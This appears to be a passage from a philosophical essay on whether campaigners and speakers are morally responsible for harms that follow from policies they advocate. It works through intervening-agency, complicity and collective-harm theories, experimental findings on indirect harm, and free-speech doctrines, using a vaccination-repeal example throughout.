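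Listeners who stay silent may also strengthen a speaker's position, even if they don't agree with him. Langton discusses a case from the philosopher Ishani Maitra in which a man on a subway train shouts racist abuse at an Arab woman while the other passengers look on. Maitra argues that their silence gives him a certain authority. He may instead draw most of it from prejudices that were already common, in which case the passengers contribute less.

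Staying silent may also make a person complicit. Donohue, in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, considers a board member who knows that his company is doing something seriously wrong and never mentions it. He may not have intended to help, and speaking up might have changed nothing, so accounts of complicity based on intention or causal contribution have trouble explaining what he did wrong. Donohue argues that we have duties concerning how other people reason about what to do, and that the board member is complicit because he had such a duty to speak and didn't.

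This requires an account of when people must speak. Donohue borrows from Lackey, who thinks the duty to object resembles the duty to give to charity. Nobody has to object every time, and how much someone must do depends partly on her social position and on what others are already doing. The epidemiologist would have a stronger duty than a junior nurse who might lose his job, but that duty would be weaker if fifty colleagues had already testified. However, Donohue's account applies only where the conduct is wrong. People who think the repeal is justified won't accept that anyone was complicit in it by keeping quiet, and they may think the complicit people were those who kept quiet about a lockdown that was ruining their neighbours.

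### Arguing for the rule

A campaigner who says "Keep the requirement" performs the same kinds of act as the speaker. She refers to a rule, urges legislators to do something about it, and may or may not persuade them. If she lowers the chance of repeal by as much as the speaker raises it, their expected effects cancel out.

Advocacy is an act even when the thing advocated is an omission, so she is still acting if, as she might say, she is only asking the legislature to leave things as they are. In the neighbouring state with the expiry clause, her ally has to ask legislators to vote to renew the requirement, while its opponents ask them to do nothing, but both sides are advocating. Langton makes a related point about orders, using the example of a master whose commands lapse every day at sunset. If he repeats a command at that moment, nothing changes, but the command stays in force because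 he repeated it.

Someone who argues for a new restriction, such as a stay-at-home order, is asking the state to threaten people with fines, so she can't claim to be asking it to leave them alone. Her request may be entirely justified, but if the policy goes badly, she can't say that she only talked.

People are more willing to count advocacy as an act when they admire the result. In 1959 Hart argued against Britain's criminal law on homosexuality. Langton reports that his work became the nearest thing to a manifesto for a campaign whose first success was the decriminalization of homosexual acts in 1967. Hart had no power to change the law, and Parliament might have changed it without him. Yet Langton credits him with doing more than most liberal philosophers to make liberal ideals a reality. If Hart deserves some credit for helping to lift a restriction, the speaker can't avoid all blame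 by saying she only argued for lifting one. Similarly, campaigners who take credit for the lives a requirement saves can't deny responsibility for the children it keeps out of school.

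## Does responsibility pass through another person's decision?

Arguing for a repeal is an act, but it could affect a child only through other people's decisions. Legislators voted, and some parents then left their children unvaccinated. Many people think a free choice of this kind shifts responsibility to whoever makes it, leaving those who acted earlier with less or none.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known version of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They held that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility for a harm. Bazargan-Forward quotes two further conditions in *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016). The second person must not be acting in concert with the first, and must either intend the harm or recklessly court it.

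The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a man who sets a bomb beside a prison wall, knowing that the explosion will kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. A stranger walks past and relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. Under the usual legal rule, the man who set the bomb did not cause the guard's death.

In 1989 the legal scholar Glanville Williams applied the idea to persuasion. I may urge you to do something and make it much more likely that you will, but in his view I don't cause you to do it in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil.

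### An official who trusts the advocate

Suppose a health official has the power to lift the vaccination requirement. An advocate shows him evidence that nobody will come to harm, and he lifts it in good faith. The evidence is wrong, and children die. We can check Hart and Honoré's conditions against this official, and against another who reads the forecast of 20 deaths and thinks the families' freedom is worth it:

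| Condition for relieving the advocate | Official who believes nobody will die | Official who accepts the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| He acts freely | Yes | Yes |
| He acts deliberately | Yes | Yes |
| He is informed | No | Yes |
| He isn't acting in concert with her | Probably | Probably |
| He intends the harm or recklessly courts it | No | Only if the risk was unjustified |

The trusting official fails two of the conditions, so the principle does not reduce the advocate's responsibility, even though he decided freely. This is surely the right result if she misled him. But the principle gives the same result if she presented her evidence honestly and made a mistake that anyone might have made. She then needs a different defence, such as that she had good reason to believe what she told him.

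In law, recklessness roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. So if an official accepts the forecast and lifts the rule without justification, he is reckless, and his recklessness relieves the advocate. She isn't relieved if lifting the rule was justified, though she then hardly needs to be. An advocate would therefore do better to persuade a reckless official than a conscientious one, which is hard to accept as a moral rule.

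The Encyclopedia's summary of the case law adds another condition, that the later person must act independently of any motive the first person supplied. An advocate who changes an official's mind has supplied a motive. If the official had already decided, the advocate didn't supply one, but she probably made no difference either.

The parents' decisions come later in the causal chain. If the speaker called for repeal but begged every parent to vaccinate, a parent who refused anyway wouldn't be acting on a motive she supplied. But he probably thinks the vaccine is dangerous, in which case he is negligent at worst, and negligence alone doesn't usually break the chain in law. The child who passes on the infection is too young to count as a responsible agent. Hart and Honoré's principle fits someone who deliberately exploits another person's mistake, so it doesn't fit a series of people who mean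 no harm.

The same holds for an advocate of restrictions. If a scientist tells a minister that closing schools will save thousands of lives, and the minister closes them in good faith, the minister neither intends nor recklessly risks the harm to pupils. His decision doesn't relieve the scientist of responsibility if the closure turns out to have saved nobody.

None of this shows that either advocate is guilty. The principle only removes responsibility that already exists, so we would still have to show that the advocate contributed to the harm and had no adequate justification or excuse.

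### Where does the intuition come from?

Sanford Kadish, a legal scholar who defended a similar view of causation in criminal law, wrote in 1997 that we have "an ingrained view of the world" in which how a harm comes about is central to blame. We don't treat recklessness about what another person might do the same as recklessness about the weather. But he admitted that the source of this view is "a bit mysterious". Samuel Scheffler had already called the idea "an intuition in search of a foundation".

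Hart and Honoré tried to justify the claim that nobody can cause another person's free action by arguing that a free action starts something new in the world. Michael Moore has criticized that defence at length, and the claim is hard to reconcile with ordinary life. If I ask a stranger the way to the station and she tells me, she answers freely, but my question surely had something to do with her answering.

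Moore also thinks Hart and Honoré's account is incomplete because it only allows for sudden breaks in a causal chain, while causal responsibility can also fade gradually. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for much that happens today, but his causal responsibility for it faded away long ago, and nobody can point to the moment when it ended.

The courts don't apply the principle consistently, as *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) shows with a series of English cases. In one, a man stabbed a woman who then refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. Her refusal was free, deliberate and informed, yet the court held that he had caused her death. In another, the House of Lords treated a drug addict's decision to inject himself as free and informed, though it was presumably less free than the woman's, and so held that his supplier had not caused his death.

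Wallace is a still harder case. A woman threw acid over a former lover, who survived in constant pain. When his doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal, and doctors there gave him a lethal injection. The trial judge thought his decision and the Belgian doctors' broke the chain of causation, and dismissed the murder charge. The Court of Appeal sent the charge to the jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

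*Novus Actus and Beyond* recommends an alternative from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that the more "expectable" someone's behaviour is, "whether voluntary or not", the less likely it is to break a causal connection. He also compared a person's decision to a trigger. If a slight push sets it off, most of the explanation lies in the person, but if it takes an enormous push, the decision belongs partly to whoever pushed. The man in Wallace had clung to life through months of agony, so his decision to die belonged partly to his attacker.

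Feinberg's test is more useful than Hart and Honoré's for advocacy because it allows for degrees. In the repeal example, a legislator who had always disliked the requirement needed little persuading, so he is mostly responsible for his own vote. The speaker is much more responsible for the vote of a legislator who had defended the requirement for years and changed her mind after hearing the speech. The parents' refusals don't break the connection at all on this test, since the forecasters expected them.

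### Gewirth's intervening action

Alan Gewirth (1981) defended a stricter principle about moral responsibility. In his example, described in Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, and that if the terrorists then carry out their threat, Abrams isn't responsible for the deaths, because the terrorists' action came between his refusal and those deaths.

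On Gewirth's principle, an earlier person always loses all moral responsibility for a harm if someone else later acts knowing the relevant circumstances and either intends the harm or causes it recklessly. Gewirth argues that the later action is the more direct cause and is sufficient for the harm, whereas Abrams's refusal is not.

But no action is sufficient for an explosion without the right circumstances, such as a working bomb. If the circumstances include the terrorists' determination to carry out their threat, Abrams's refusal is sufficient too.

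Another objection, from lecture notes at Pomona College, is that the principle covers every kind of action, including those that violate nobody's rights. Suppose the terrorists demand only that Abrams wear a red tie, and he refuses because he dislikes red. On Gewirth's principle, he bears no moral responsibility if they then destroy the city. Some students suggested restricting the principle to cases that involve rights, but then we need to know why it would be right about responsibility only in those cases. Michael Zimmerman also criticized principles of this kind in a 1985 article on intervening agents.

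Abrams is right not to torture his mother, but we can explain this without claiming that he bears no responsibility for what follows. He has an overwhelming justification for refusing, whereas a man who merely dislikes red has none.

Gewirth's principle does not cover legislators who act in good faith. If they are reckless, the principle implies that the speaker bears no responsibility for the resulting harm, even if she spent years encouraging them to be reckless.

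### The employee and the vandal

Most writers ask whether a later person's choice makes the earlier person's conduct less bad, but Bazargan-Forward asks whether it makes the later person's conduct worse.

He calls a harm "agentially mediated" when three things are true. The earlier person's act significantly raises the chance that someone else will voluntarily do something harmful. Without that act, the other person wouldn't have done it and the harm wouldn't have happened. And the earlier person knows this, or is in a position to know it.

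In one of his cases, a woman whose car is being repaired wants to take part in an illegal street race. A friend lends her a car, knowing what it is for, and she hits a pedestrian. In another, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The friend knew what would probably happen, while the worker should have known but didn't.

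Bazargan-Forward argues that the vandal wrongs the worker as well as the owners of the property. If the vandal escapes, the owners may demand compensation from the worker, because his negligence contributed to the damage. Whether he owes it depends on what the vandal does after she finds the keys. She uses his mistake for a purpose he rejects, and so makes him answerable for a harm he never wanted. He can complain that she made him a contributor to the theft, and she has no similar complaint against him because he didn't make her steal.

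If the worker had left the parking brake off and a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a building, he might owe just as much, but nobody would have wronged him.

Bazargan-Forward doesn't think it matters that the worker could have avoided this by taking the keys. A woman who goes out for ice cream in a neighbourhood full of muggers could have stayed at home, but the mugger still wrongs her. He even accepts that a man who throws his unwanted guns out of a car window in a violent area is wronged by the criminal who picks one up and kills somebody, though he thinks the man isn't entitled to complain because it would be hypocritical. This is hard to believe, because someone so indifferent to whether others misuse his guns seems to have given up any claim that they not make him answerable for the misuse.

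If Bazargan-Forward is right, the later person usually has more to answer for, since she commits two wrongs, but that doesn't make the earlier person less responsible. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether an intervening choice reduces the earlier person's responsibility. Sometimes the earlier person is less responsible simply because he imposed less risk. The worker typically imposed less risk than the vandal did, because he created only some chance of a theft, which created only some chance of damage.

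The speaker fits Bazargan-Forward's definition badly. She raised the chance of repeal by one percentage point, which may not be significant, and the legislature would almost certainly have repealed the requirement without her. Bazargan-Forward sets aside cases where the harm would have happened anyway.

The legislators don't wrong her by voting for repeal, because they are doing what she asked. But if she begged parents to vaccinate, those who refuse make her a contributor to something she rejects. If their refusal is wrong, she has a complaint against them, though a much smaller one than the family of a child who dies has.

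Another matter Bazargan-Forward leaves open is the difference between enabling someone and motivating them. The friend who lends the car gives the driver the means to race. If he had instead talked a reluctant driver into racing, he would have given her a reason. He suspects that the difference matters. (Enabling here means giving a person the means to act, which is broader than removing a barrier to harm.)

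The speaker motivates legislators by giving them reasons to repeal the rule, and if they repeal it, she has also helped give parents the opportunity to refuse. Motivating can seem worse than providing an opportunity, because the persuader creates the wish to race, while the lender only helps someone who already has it. It can also seem better, because the driver can examine an argument and reject it. This feature of persuasion matters to Mill's and Scanlon's defences of free speech.

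### Fully to blame for what someone else does

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that another person's free choice need not reduce one's own blame at all. In his example, which uses characters from the television series *The Wire*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's partner, whose death Omar thinks was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, believing there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will take revenge. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone, and does.

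Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of killing him. In both cases Stringer directly controls the movement of his body, whether of his tongue and lips or of his finger. He intends the movement to lead to Mouzone's death, and it does, in roughly the way he expected. If this is enough to make him fully to blame when he shoots, it should be enough when he speaks. Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable for telling Omar the truth, but he thinks morality differs from the law here.

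Stringer is fully but not solely to blame, because Omar is fully to blame too. Each man's blame depends on his own attitudes. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, only Omar is to blame for the brutality.

One objection is that Stringer has less control over Omar than over a gun, since Omar might notice a police car and go home. Blomberg replies that some people are very predictable, and also that unreliable methods don't excuse a killer. Someone who murders people with elaborate contraptions that would fail if one small part were out of place is still fully to blame when they work.

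Another objection is that responsibility for someone else's action is only second-class, like a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash he could no longer avoid. Blomberg answers that we blame the driver less than we blame a murderer because he was reckless, not because his responsibility comes from an earlier decision. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, we would blame him fully.

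This is convincing about Stringer, but Stringer intends the death. Suppose he tells Omar only because he thinks a grieving man should know what happened, while foreseeing an 80% chance of revenge. Many people would blame him much less, and some wouldn't blame him at all. But it would be appalling for him to fire a gun to scare off a dog, foreseeing an 80% chance that the bullet will hit Mouzone. Some of the difference may come from Omar's claim to know the truth, which is a stronger reason to act than scaring off a dog. But the difference also suggests that an intervening choice matters more when the earlier person only foresees the harm.

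The speaker only foresees the deaths. Blomberg thinks people can also be partly to blame for wrongs that they recklessly or negligently bring about through others. Whether the speaker was reckless depends on whether the freedom of 50,000 families a year justified the risk, and so on the merits of the repeal. His argument does defeat the common defence that a speaker isn't responsible for what her hearers do if what she said was true, because Stringer told Omar nothing but the truth.

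### Complicity

People who accuse advocates of sharing in a wrong often call them complicit. Boult (2024), in *Epistemic Complicity*, describes a widely accepted distinction between direct responsibility for one's own wrongdoing and indirect responsibility for someone else's. Complicity is usually a form of indirect responsibility, and philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally participate, whether or not their participation changes the result. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman made much difference. On this view, the speaker can't excuse herself by pointing out that she added only one percentage point. But she joined a campaign to repeal a rule, not to kill children, so we still have to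 decide whether the deaths are part of what the campaign did or only a consequence of it.

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, summarize a theory that they had developed in a 2013 book, and they require a causal contribution. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, they distinguish four groups:

- "shady non-contributors", who have no causal relation to the harm
- complicit contributors who aren't blameworthy
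- complicit contributors who are blameworthy, to varying degrees
- co-principals, who carry out the wrong together

A man who wears the campaign's badge at home and never speaks about it is at most a shady non-contributor. The speaker contributes if her speeches help bring about the repeal. A legislator who plans the repeal with colleagues and votes for it is more like a co-principal. Contributors may escape blame if someone coerced them or if they were choosing a lesser evil. A speaker who believes the requirement does more harm than repeal would is claiming to choose the lesser evil.

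Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, applies the argument about the silent board member to what people say. Our duties concerning how others reason include speaking sincerely, being reasonably accurate, and taking care not to confirm false beliefs.

Donohue presents failing in such a duty as one way to become complicit, though not the only way. An advantage of this view is that complicity depends on something an advocate controls. Suppose the speaker has read the forecast of 20 deaths but tells legislators that nobody will die. If they wrongly repeal the rule, she is complicit even if they needed no persuading. If she instead gives them the forecast and argues honestly that freedom is worth the deaths, she has met at least some of her duties to them. Donohue also thinks we are normally entitled to give people good reasons without first working out whether this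 will make them behave worse. So a doctor may tell a hostile committee the truth about a vaccine even if her evidence might make the members more determined to end the requirement.

On all of these accounts, a speaker is complicit only if someone else did wrong, so calling the speaker complicit can't help to show that the repeal was wrong.

### What the 0.2 deaths leave out

For someone deciding whether to campaign, the right figures are one expected death for the whole campaign and 0.2 for the speaker, before counting any benefits. They look different once the repeal has passed, because we then know that one of the 45 chances in 100 came up:

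| What tipped the decision | Probability, given that the repeal passed | Expected share of the 20 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the campaign did | 40 in 45 | 17.8 |
| The other campaigners | 4 in 45 | 1.8 |
| The speaker | 1 in 45 | 0.4 |

The speaker's figure has risen from 0.2 to about 0.4, although she has done nothing more. Neither number is a count of deaths she caused. If causing the deaths means making the difference to whether they happened, she caused either all 20 or none.

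The campaign got the rule repealed and she was a fifth of the campaign, but it doesn't follow that she must answer for four deaths. Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why dividing up a total in this way is a mistake. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people on your own while a fifth person takes your place on the platform. If each rescuer on the platform gets credit for 25 lives, you should join them, but then the ten people die needlessly, since the miners would have been saved without you.

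When someone is deciding what to do, the difference she would make matters more than her share of the responsibility. If another celebrity would have given the same speeches in her place, a speaker's expected effect may be close to zero.

Yet making a difference can't be all that matters for responsibility. Parfit also describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, but clearly both have done something wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself.

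Votes often have this structure. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators vote for repeal and 51 votes are enough. No single vote was decisive, because the repeal would have passed with 59. But it would have failed if any ten of the 60 had voted the other way, and each of the 60 belongs to many such groups. The lack of a decisive vote therefore doesn't mean that nobody repealed the rule.

Some legal theorists apply a test like J. L. Mackie's theory of causation to such cases. Any 51 of the 60 votes were sufficient for repeal, and each vote was necessary for some set of 51 to be sufficient, so every legislator who voted for repeal was a cause of it. A speech is harder to place, because we don't know whether it was necessary for any legislator's vote. Courts face a similar difficulty when someone has destroyed a ship's life preserver and a sailor drowns, because they don't know whether anyone would have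 thrown it in time. They sometimes ask, in effect, whether the act was necessary for the harm to be as likely as it was. The speaker meets that test, since without her the chance of repeal would have been 44% instead of 45%.

The law is less consistent about removing protections. If two people start separate fires that join and burn down a house, both are normally liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. But suppose a lifeguard needs a boat to reach a swimmer, and one person steals the oars while another makes a hole in the hull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that courts mostly hold nobody liable in cases like this, where each of two people independently prevents a rescue. It is hard to see a moral reason for treating them more leniently than the people who started the fires.

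### When no single voice is decisive

Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that expected effects can explain why it is wrong to contribute to a collective harm even when one's own contribution will almost certainly change nothing. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. Each purchase therefore adds one chicken on average. The speaker's 0.2 deaths come from the same kind of reasoning.

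Julia Nefsky replied that some collective harms have no trigger. In another of Parfit's cases, many people each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will be shared equally among wounded men in the desert. If there are 10,000 men, each pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, and perhaps no single pint makes any of them less thirsty. If so, no pint is a trigger as the twenty-fifth chicken was, and multiplying a pint's chance of making a difference by the size of that difference gives zero.

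A legislature's vote has a trigger, because one vote separates a repeal that passes from one that fails. It is less clear whether persuading a legislator before the vote has one too. She may come to support repeal because she has a general sense that voters want it, and she might have had the same sense with one fewer letter or speech. Kagan could say that some number of letters must make her switch, even if nobody knows which number. That seems plausible for a decision as definite as a vote, but it leaves open how likely any particular letter is to make the difference. The repeal example stipulates that the speaker added one percentage point, an effect too small for anyone to measure in a real campaign.

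Nefsky later proposed that a person can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Whether she helps depends, roughly, on whether the result might still have failed to come about for lack of enough acts like hers. This would explain why the timing of a speech matters. While the repeal was in doubt, the speaker could help to bring it about even if her speech changed no votes. If 90 of the 100 legislators had already firmly committed to vote for it, she would only have been expressing support.

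A scientist who joins 2,000 others in signing an open letter calling for a lockdown can help bring it about even if her signature isn't decisive.

### Experiments on indirect harm

Psychologists have tested whether people judge indirect harm more leniently, but they don't all define "indirect" the same way. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron (2002) compared actions that harm someone directly with actions that produce the same harm as a by-product, with no second person intervening in either case.

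Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated part of this work with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 people recruited online in the United States. In one story, an official wants to break the rules to stop a recovered alcoholic from getting the next available liver. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In the other, a zookeeper can save most of his species from a parasite by poisoning either the animals that carry it or the parasite itself. Five species will die out either way. Participants read both stories and, for each, said which option was morally worse or that the two were equal.

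On average they judged the direct option to be worse. These are the effect sizes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Participants | Liver transplant | Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| 46 students in Hong Kong | d = 0.55 (0.23 to 0.86) | d = 0.41 (0.11 to 0.71) |
| 314 people in the United States | d = 0.24 (0.12 to 0.34) | d = 0.36 (0.24 to 0.47) |

Royzman and Baron had found a larger effect, d = 0.70, with 54 participants and eight stories. When Ziano and colleagues pooled that result with their own, they got 0.47 for the transplant story and 0.46 for the zoo, so those averages are partly based on the study they were checking.

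The smaller effects are consistent with considerable disagreement. The averages for the American participants imply that slightly more than half saw no moral difference between the two ways of cheating the patient. About 30% thought the direct way was worse, and about 15% thought the indirect way was. The results suggest that some people would judge the speaker more leniently because the deaths are a by-product of what she wants. They don't show whether the legislators' decision makes any difference.

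Other experiments do put a second person between an agent and a harm. In Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level. When somebody else pressed the switch and the participant only helped with the test, 37 of 40 continued to the end. This shows that people are more willing to take part when another person does the final act, but not that they are less to blame.

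Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) studied blame more directly, using real money. One participant could divide a sum fairly, divide it unfairly, or hand the decision to a second participant, who would also gain from an unfair division. Those who lost out could then pay to punish the others. When the second participant chose the unfair division, that participant received most of the punishment. Advocating repeal differs from handing over a decision, because the speaker never had the power to choose and recommended repeal to the people who did. The first participant had that power and gave it up without recommending anything.

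Neeru Paharia and colleagues found in 2009 that leniency towards indirect agents can depend on whether people compare them with direct ones. Their participants read about a drug company that either raised the price of a cancer drug itself or sold the drug to a smaller firm, which raised the price even further. People who read only one version judged the company less harshly when it had sold the drug. The leniency disappeared when people saw both versions.

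## Does a right to advocate a policy remove responsibility for its results?

In most democracies, a speaker has a right to advocate a policy, but that right doesn't by itself remove her responsibility for the results. It is mainly a claim that other people, especially governments, may not stop or punish her for speaking. For example, a man who tells his dying father that he never loved him is within his rights, but he may still have done something terrible.

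A legal right to speak need not rest on a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* points out that a consequentialist might support the legal right only because people are better off when the law protects speech. That reason would have no bearing on whether a particular speech was right or wrong. To see whether the speaker's right excuses her, we have to look at why she was given it.

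### Mill's corn dealer

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people who silence an opinion may be suppressing the truth, or a part of it that nobody else is stating. Even when the opinion is false, he argued, people who never hear it hold their own true beliefs as dogma. The Victorian Web explains that Mill also thought fallible people have no rational grounds for their beliefs unless others are free to dispute them.

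Mill made an exception for speech that amounts to "a positive instigation to some mischievous act". A newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who shouts the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, or hands it round there on a placard. Outside the house, nobody has time to answer the opinion before the mob attacks.

A speech to legislators who will vote next month is much more like the newspaper article, because the speaker's opponents have weeks to reply. So Mill would not punish her. But he didn't say that everyone who writes for a newspaper is blameless. If a journalist invents a story about a corn dealer hoarding grain, and a reader attacks the dealer weeks later, we can blame the journalist whether or not the law should punish him.

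Riley (2005) reads Mill as holding that speech does affect other people, but that leaving it alone is usually the best policy, except where it does severe damage. *Freedom of Expression and the Liberalism of Fear* draws on Mill to defend a legal system that tolerates a great deal of false speech, but admits that such systems have substantial moral costs. If tolerating false speech has moral costs, the people who produce it surely bear some responsibility.

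### Scanlon's principle

T. M. Scanlon went further in a 1972 article, *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*. He proposed what he called the Millian Principle, which says that two kinds of harm can't help to justify a legal restriction on speech:

- the harm of coming to have false beliefs because of what someone said
- harm from later acts, where the speech contributed only by leading people to think those acts worth performing

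The 20 deaths in the repeal example are harms of the second kind, since the speaker contributes only by convincing legislators that repeal is worth voting for. On Scanlon's principle, a government couldn't use those deaths to justify banning her campaign, even if it were certain they would happen.

The principle protects people who give others reasons to act, such as someone who persuades a robber that a bank deserves to lose its money. It does not protect people who give others the means, such as someone who tells the robber the combination of the bank's safe. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, a teaching handout, asks which of these telling him about the bank's lax security would be. It seems to be both a reason to choose that bank and a means of robbing it. An advocate who drafts a repeal bill for a busy legislator is in a similar position.

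Scanlon defended the principle by arguing that a government is legitimate only if citizens can accept its authority while still deciding for themselves what to believe. They couldn't decide for themselves if they let it shield them from arguments that might mislead them. This argument limits what governments may do, mainly for the sake of the audience. The speaker benefits because other people are entitled to hear her. It doesn't follow that the parents of a child who dies would be wrong to blame her.

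Scanlon (2011) later gave up this defence in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, calling his early appeal to autonomy a mistake and "implausibly broad". If governments could never restrict speech to protect people from false beliefs, they couldn't forbid false advertising. He now starts from the interests that people have as speakers, as listeners and as members of a society where others can speak and listen.

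Scanlon still accepts the principle for public debate about how we should govern ourselves, including a campaign for repeal. We have an important interest in making up our own minds about political questions, and a government with the power to ban misleading political speech would threaten that interest. These are good reasons not to prosecute the speaker but much weaker reasons not to criticize her, because a bereaved father who calls her reckless doesn't stop anybody from hearing her or agreeing with her.

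### Can people help what they believe?

Simpson (2013) objects in *Intellectual Agency and Responsibility for Belief in Free Speech Theory* that arguments like Scanlon's early one exaggerate how far people govern their own minds. A parent can't decide to believe that measles is harmless the way she can decide to say it. Our beliefs result from what we have seen and heard. We can influence them indirectly, for instance by choosing what to read, but Simpson thinks this control is too weak to support a right to free speech.

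Simpson argues that legislators are still responsible even if they couldn't help being persuaded by the speaker. People want credit when their beliefs are true or well founded, although they didn't choose those beliefs either, so they should accept being answerable when they go wrong. And if all the blame passed from the legislators to the speaker, it would then pass from her to whoever had persuaded her, and so on, and we would never find anyone it was useful to hold to account.

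Like Blomberg, Simpson thinks speaker and listener can both be to blame. How much the speaker is to blame depends partly on her methods, so someone who goads or bullies a person into acting badly is more culpable than someone whose remark sets off something she didn't foresee.

The argument about credit shows that holding people answerable for their beliefs is useful, which may not be enough to show that they deserve blame. But an advocate doesn't need much control over her beliefs to be responsible for what she says. She may become convinced that a vaccine is dangerous without choosing to, but she can still choose whether to check before telling a million people.

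### Incitement and petitioning in American law

American law protects political advocacy unusually strongly. In the US Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a Ku Klux Klan leader had told a filmed rally that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government continued to suppress white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating crime and violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison. The court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may forbid advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is:

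- directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action, and
- likely to incite or produce such action.

A speech for repeal falls well short of this line. A legislator who votes for repeal breaks no law, neither does a parent who declines the vaccine once the requirement has gone, and the deaths may be years away. But someone who urges a crowd to push past the police into a park closed by a lockdown might well meet both conditions. A concurring opinion in *Brandenburg* quotes Justice Brandeis on the right "to strive for better conditions through new legislation", which is what a person arguing for repeal is doing.

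Another line of cases protects people who ask the government for something. It began in 1961 with the US Supreme Court's *Eastern R. Conf. v. Noerr Motors*. Truck operators in Pennsylvania had sued 24 railroads and their public relations firm for allegedly conspiring to monopolize long-distance freight. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the railroads had run a publicity campaign that made their propaganda look spontaneous, and the state's governor had vetoed a bill allowing heavier trucks.

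The railroads won. The US Supreme Court said in 1972 that truckers had no antitrust claim based on "mere attempts to influence" the passage or enforcement of laws. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after *Noerr* and a 1965 case. It doesn't protect a "sham", in which a company uses the petitioning process itself to obstruct a competitor. In *Noerr* the court called the railroads' deception reprehensible but said it made no difference under antitrust law, so the judges evidently saw no contradiction in protecting a campaign and condemning how the railroads had run it.

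Shiffrin's *Speech, Death, and Double Effect* (2003) explains why the law and morality might reasonably differ here. Many people think it worse to intend harm than merely to foresee it. Yet under *Brandenburg*, a speaker can't be prosecuted for openly hoping that her audience will break the law someday. By contrast, in 1997 the Supreme Court refused to recognize a right to assisted suicide, partly because other people might then pressure vulnerable patients into dying, even though the patients who wanted to use the right themselves did not intend this.

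Shiffrin argues that this odd pattern may be defensible in law. Freedom of speech would lose its value if speakers had to answer in court whenever they persuaded someone to do wrong, whereas a right to control one's own death doesn't depend in the same way on ignoring its side effects. This gives courts a reason to leave speakers alone, but it may not apply when the rest of us judge someone whose speech led to a crime they hoped for.

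### Limiting false claims about health

Some philosophers would allow more legal limits on speech than American courts do. Unterreiner argues in *Going Viral* that a state may sometimes limit false claims by anti-vaccine campaigns, even if it may restrict people's liberty only to prevent physical harm to others. In one of his examples, a man reads an anti-vaccine pamphlet through a loudspeaker in a mountain village, knowing that loud noises there set off avalanches, and five people die. The example shows that speaking can kill, but the noise would have killed them whatever the man had read, so it doesn't help with cases where speech causes harm by persuading people.

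His other examples are closer. The head of a cigarette company in 1952 knows from her own scientists that smoking causes cancer, but advertises cigarettes as safe. A man shouts "Fire!" in a full cinema as a joke, and the crowd tramples seven people. In both cases other people's choices come between the words and the injuries, and we still hold the speaker responsible.

Unterreiner thinks a speaker can be responsible for what listeners do if the speaker could be fairly sure how they would respond. That depends on what the listeners knew, whether their response was reasonable, how much authority the speaker had, and whether the listeners were in a state to think clearly. He wouldn't let the state fine his imaginary Aunt Muriel for telling her friends that vaccines cause autism, since nobody takes her for an authority. He is thinking of organizations that present themselves as sources of expertise,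 and of measures milder than fines, such as compulsory warning labels. He suggests that the state should act only if it is about 99% certain that a claim is false and if believing it would do serious harm.

Even that standard would produce some mistakes. If officials restricted 1,000 claims, each 99% likely to be false, about ten would be true. A warning label makes these mistakes less harmful than a ban would, because people can still read the claim and argue about it.

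The proposal also covers only part of a political campaign. It might apply to an organization that tells parents the vaccine causes autism. It wouldn't apply to the speaker in the repeal example if she quotes the forecast of 20 deaths correctly and argues that freedom is worth those deaths, because she has made no false empirical claim.

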